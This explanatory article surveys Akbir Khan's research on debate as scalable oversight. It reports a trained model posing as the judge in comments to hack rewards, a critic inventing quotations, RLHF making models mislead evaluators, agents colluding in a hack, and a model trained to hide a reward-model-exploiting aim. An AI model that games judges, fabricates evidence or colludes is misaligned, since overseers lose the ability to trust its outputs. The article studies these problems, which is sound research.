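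In the comparison runs, where Alice had no opponent, her rewards kept rising while her accuracy peaked and then fell. She had learned to insert comments in which she posed as the judge or as Bob. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained such comments. With Bob present, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer, and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak.

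That peak was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without Bob and 77.3% for training on the true answers. Debate recovered 2.1 of the 4.7 points that training on AI feedback had lost, or about 45%. The stability is more useful than the two extra points because, on a task with no answer key, developers couldn't see when accuracy had begun to fall and wouldn't know when to stop training.

Hacking may have been delayed partly because Alice changed more slowly in the debate runs, which used a learning rate four times lower and spent about half of each batch training Bob. Debate also worked only with limits on Bob. In early runs without word limits, Bob won almost every time by writing long texts, which the judge preferred. The same bias had led Khan and colleagues to enforce word limits in 2024. In a blog post that shares the paper's title, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen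 and Kenton add that accuracy collapsed in those runs. They worry that a short word limit may also prevent Bob from explaining a subtle error.

The method can succeed even if Bob is dishonest, because developers would keep only Alice's first answer after training. Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare Bob to a defence lawyer who argues as strongly as possible whatever the truth. Khan and colleagues tested a different use, in which a person reads the debate to decide what to believe. A critic that misleads the judge may be tolerable in training if Alice still improves, but it would mislead a person who relies on the verdict.

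These results support Molloy's version of the claim about best-of-N better than Khan's. Best-of-N selection does reproduce the basic pattern of judge hacking and shows that a critic can reduce the hacking. But Gould and colleagues found no significant benefit from also selecting the critic's arguments, and in DeepMind's preliminary runs, training with a fixed critic did no better than training without one. Selection alone would therefore not have revealed how much depended on training the critic.

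### Debaters trained to be honest

A commenter whom Khan addressed as Tao pointed out that the debaters had been trained to be honest, another limitation the paper had acknowledged. Such training can make a model worse at lying even when it doesn't refuse to lie, so the debater with the correct answer might win because its opponent was a poor liar, not because the truth was easier to defend. Khan agreed that this was "a major limitation". The team had tried the base version of GPT-4, which lacks that training, but it could hardly follow the instructions. Khan wanted models trained only to be helpful, which no major developer offered at the time.

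The problem persisted in 2026. Carro and colleagues required each debater to keep the same position on the wider topic, partly because models trained to be truthful might otherwise drift towards agreement. Elasky and colleagues let the critic choose its side, which avoids forcing it to lie but does not test how well debate works against a skilled liar.

Training offers a partial test because it can reduce a model's reluctance to deceive. Early in the DeepMind runs, Bob often conceded that Alice was right. By the end, Bob rarely did, even when instructed to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words, Bob routinely invented quotations and falsely accused Alice of misreading the problem, and the judge often believed these claims. Giving Alice a rebuttal made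 the judge more reliable, though she also resorted to capital letters and accusations.

Kenton and colleagues also instructed Alice to give wrong answers. Early in training she did so, and sometimes revealed the instruction. Later she stopped following it and reached about the same peak accuracy as before, because solving the problem was the easier way to win. This is encouraging, but training can override an instruction much more easily than a tendency to deceive learned in earlier training. Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild test and leave the harder one to future work. Tao's objection therefore still applies to the 2024 figures, and the invented quotations show that a model that avoids lying at first can start to lie quite quickly.

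### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Even a judge with no biases could pick the wrong side if the honest debater cannot find the error in a false argument. *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* reports on trials of the 2018 protocol with human debaters and judges. It describes how a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal flaw that is very hard to find.

The prime-counting game from 2018 worked because Bob could tell which half of the range Alice had miscounted. Suppose Alice claims that a number with several hundred digits is prime, but it is actually the product of two large primes. Fast tests can show Bob that the number is not prime without revealing its factors. Alice argues that the number has no factor from 2 up to its square root, then splits that range in half and claims that neither half contains a factor.

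Bob knows that one of these two claims is false but not which one. He has to guess, and then guess again each time Alice splits the range. After twenty rounds, the chance that he has always picked the half containing the factor is about one in a million. The debate will almost certainly end at a number that doesn't divide Alice's number, and the judge will side with her.

The judge can't avoid this by distrusting every long argument, because Alice could argue the same way for a number that really is prime. In both cases Bob can only express a tiny doubt about each step. More persuasive debaters wouldn't necessarily help either, because Bob still wouldn't know where the error is.

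Theorists have looked for protocols that limit the damage. In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate, in which one side breaks a claim into smaller claims and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. Irving says the protocol requires, among other things, that the argument be stable, meaning roughly that small errors in those estimates must not overturn the conclusion. The argument about factors is not stable, because a single false claim among an astronomical number of true ones makes the conclusion false.

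Questions about short stories hardly test the problem of obfuscated arguments, because both debaters can read the whole story, about 5,000 words, and the passage that exposes a false answer is often short enough to quote. When human judges went wrong in the 2024 debates, it was usually because the correct debater had chosen poor quotations, not because a long chain of reasoning had concealed an error. Irving has commented that later scalable oversight experiments, whether or not they used debate, were "too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem". He thinks researchers need more human trials and datasets built to provoke obfuscated arguments.

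In one of the DeepMind experiments, Kenton and colleagues used the true answers to train Bob in two ways. Bob learned reasonably well when they rewarded correct classification of Alice's solutions, but slowly when they rewarded convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The judge may have been too inconsistent or too hard to persuade, so the slow progress is not evidence of obfuscated arguments. But it does show a related difficulty, which is that a critic's ability to recognise a wrong answer may not be enough to persuade the judge.

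## Khan's other research and public statements

Khan wrote about interactions between AI systems before working on debate. According to MATS, Khan developed machine-learning systems at the companies Tractable and Spherical Defence Labs and made grants for the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation and conflict between AI systems.

### Many agents learning together

*Why we need prosocial agents* (2021) grew out of Khan's application for a research fellowship. Khan expected competing developers to build advanced AI, to train it partly through interactions between agents, and to let it keep learning after release. Khan worried that competition would favour selfish agents, because others can exploit an agent that always cooperates.

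The post cites Axelrod and Hamilton's work on the evolution of cooperation, which used the repeated prisoner's dilemma. With the usual payoffs, two players who cooperate in a round get 3 points each, and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Over ten rounds, an agent that always cooperates scores 0 against one that always defects, which scores 50. An agent that cooperates at first and then copies its opponent's last move scores 9 against the constant defector, which scores 14. Two such copying agents score 30 each when they play each other.

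The copying agent roughly fits what Khan calls prosocial, which means seeking cooperative outcomes while refusing to be exploited. The game also illustrates why Khan thought such agents would be hard to train after release. Defectors score 10 against each other, but a lone copying agent among them scores only 9, so training it for a higher score would teach it to defect.

Khan extended the argument in *Why multi-agent safety is important* (2022), with Robert Kirk as a critic. Khan argued that even if developers could make each system safe on its own, new problems would appear once many systems acted and learned together. Khan compared releasing a model to sending a well-behaved child to school, where the parents don't choose the other pupils.

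Developers can't simulate how other companies' agents will behave. Khan gives the example of two Amazon sellers whose programs each set the price of a biology book based on the other's price, and in 2011 pushed it above $23 million. Agents may also develop ways of communicating that people can't interpret, and a developer who can inspect only one of the agents sees only one side of the conversation.

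Khan also described how agents could lead each other astray by imitation. For example, a nearly aligned agent might meet another that produces more energy by damaging the environment, and copy the method because it works. The second agent might then take this as a sign that the behaviour is acceptable and go a little further. Without further training, both could end up far from what their developers wanted.

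Khan's preferred remedy was opponent shaping, in which an agent acts to influence what the others learn. The copying agent does this in a simple way, by making defection unprofitable. Khan acknowledged that the more advanced methods of the time worked only if an agent knew its opponent's parameters or learning method.

These posts were forecasts, and Khan based the second partly on experience at start-ups. Recent events support the general claim that making individual agents safe is not enough. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a swarm of OpenAI agents that secretly coordinated to hack another company, and hackers who got around safeguards by dividing an attack among several agents. But the agents in these cases cooperated, whereas Khan had mostly worried about competition between rivals. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues,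 2025), a report that Khan co-wrote, covers both by treating collusion as a separate danger from conflict and poor coordination.

Khan later told MATS that the problems of scalable oversight were best considered "primarily in the setting of multi-agent learning". Debate is one such setting, but it relies on competition between the two debaters as a safeguard, and that safeguard would fail if they colluded.

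### Does persuasiveness depend on the protocol?

In March 2024, a month after the debate paper appeared, Fabien Roger proposed a tougher comparison for debate in *Open consultancy*. An ordinary consultant defends an answer picked at random, while an open consultant chooses which answer to defend. Developers train the open consultant to be as convincing as possible, and the user accepts whichever answer it chooses.

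As before, the judge accepts a consultant's case for the correct answer with probability c_c and for the incorrect one with probability c_i. A consultant that knows c_c is higher earns more reward by defending the correct answer, even if it doesn't care about the truth. In the earlier example, where c_c was 90% and c_i was 80%, ordinary consultancy gave 55% accuracy, while an open consultant would always choose to defend the correct answer. If the two figures are swapped, ordinary consultancy gives 45% accuracy and the open consultant always defends the incorrect answer.

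Khan gave feedback on a draft of *Open consultancy*, but later objected in the comments that an argument has no fixed level of persuasiveness. The same argument may convince a judge when a consultant makes it and fail when a debater makes it. In Khan's example, a consultant could make a plausible case that the square root of 3 is rational (a ratio of two whole numbers) or that it is irrational, and a judge who isn't a mathematician might accept either.

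For instance, a consultant might point out that 1.7, 1.73 and 1.732 are all fractions and claim that the number they approach must be a fraction too. In a debate, the opponent could reply that the same reasoning would make every number a fraction, including pi.

According to Khan, the two sides' chances of winning a debate, d_c and d_i, must add up to one. But in consultancy the judge can accept both arguments or neither, so the corresponding chances, c_c and c_i, can add up to anything from zero to two.

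The constraint forces the judge to compare the answers, but it doesn't ensure that the correct one wins. A judge who picks the correct answer 30% of the time and the incorrect answer 70% of the time also satisfies it. Debate helps only if the correct side is more convincing when the judge sees both sides.

In the 2024 experiments, the model judge chose the correct side in 76% of debates but was accurate in only 54% of consultancies. This means it accepted correct consultants only 8 percentage points more often than incorrect ones.

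Khan also expected much of debate's benefit to come from the exchange between the two experts. The 2024 results support this less. The model judge did about as well after one round as after three, and in a one-round debate neither side could reply to the other. On those questions, seeing both cases side by side probably mattered more than rebuttals.

This weakens Khan's case against open consultancy in particular, because an open consultant also compares the two answers when choosing the one the judge is more likely to accept. Debate has a clear advantage only when the wrong answer is more convincing by itself but an opponent can expose its flaw. Khan pointed out that ordinary consultancy would also beat open consultancy on such questions, since a deceptive open consultant would mislead the judge every time. Roger had noted that anyone who knew they were facing such a question would do better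 to guess.

Roger estimated a 70% chance that open consultancy, after reinforcement learning, would beat both ordinary consultancy and debate on QuALITY. Roger also observed that RLHF is very similar to open consultancy, because the model chooses its own answer and learns to make it convincing.

### Evidence from RLHF

Khan was the third author of the RLHF study that Wen and colleagues published later in 2024, which provides some evidence on this disagreement. One of the study's two reward models for QuALITY was trained on human judges' verdicts from the 2024 debate study. Unlike those judges, the people who checked the RLHF-trained model's answers could consult the story.

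In the programming test, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. People in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. To imitate them, the team rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two simplest tests for the problem.

| Task and source of the reward | Share of all verdicts that were wrong, before and after RLHF | Share of wrong answers approved, before and after RLHF |
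|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, verdicts from the debate study | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general ratings of chatbots | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column, the false positive rate, covers only problems the model got wrong both before and after training. The students spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, so they hadn't become less careful. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's program.

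The RLHF result fits the earlier finding that judges became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. In both cases, one model was optimized for approval and nobody was assigned to point out its errors. The RLHF result is more worrying in one respect, because nobody assigned the model a wrong answer to defend.

It also counts against Roger's hope that training an open consultant to be convincing would move it towards the truth. The models were capable of becoming more accurate, and did when the team rewarded correct answers instead of approval. However, the models were small, with seven billion parameters, and the evaluators were short of time.

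In DeepMind's 2026 runs without an opponent, Alice was effectively an open consultant. Her accuracy rose at first, as Roger's argument predicts, and fell only after she learned to pose as the judge. So correct answers may be more convincing early in training and lose that advantage later, as the model learns better ways to mislead.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect misleading answers with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. A similar probe had almost perfectly identified flawed code from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write it, but the method did little better than chance on the RLHF model. Methods that detect deliberately trained misbehaviour may therefore miss unintended misbehaviour.

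### Work at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* (2025), a collection of ideas from its Alignment Science team, describes the same problem as the RLHF study. It compares a model to a student who is cleverer than the teacher and learns to give answers that earn high marks, even when the student knows they are wrong. The team suggested that researchers might be able to use the model's own knowledge to recognise honest answers, without working out the right answers themselves.

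Khan's forum profile lists *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), in which Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein, Khan and many others built a model like that student. They wrote documents about invented biases in reward models, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate, and trained a model on them. They then trained it to exploit some of these biases and to hide this. The model also exploited biases that the second stage had never rewarded, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models.

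Four teams of auditors then investigated the model without knowing how it had acquired its behaviour. The three teams with access to its weights and training data all found the hidden aim. The fourth, which could only send the model questions, did not. This suggests that access to a model's internals and training data can reveal things that its answers do not show, although one team's failure is weak evidence that such access is necessary. The researchers had planted the aim, and the failure of the probe in the RLHF study is a reason for caution about how well these methods would work on aims that nobody planted.

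Khan also helped create the Factorio Learning Environment (2025) with Jack Hopkins and Märt Bakler. It measures long-term planning by having models build factories in the computer game Factorio. Some tasks have a set goal, while in others the model tries to build the largest factory it can. The research group Epoch AI added the environment to its collection of benchmarks in May 2025, and Khan reposted the announcement. The benchmark tests how capable models are and doesn't address how people should supervise them.

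Khan has also worked on containing models that may be misaligned, and in a March 2025 Bluesky post called this a practical approach that complements alignment.

Khan's Bluesky profile gave the job description "dumbest overseer at @anthropic", a joke about supervising systems that know more than their supervisors. As of December 2025, MATS still listed Khan as working at Anthropic and as a doctoral candidate advised by Tim Rocktäschel and Edward Grefenstette, who both co-authored the 2024 debate paper.
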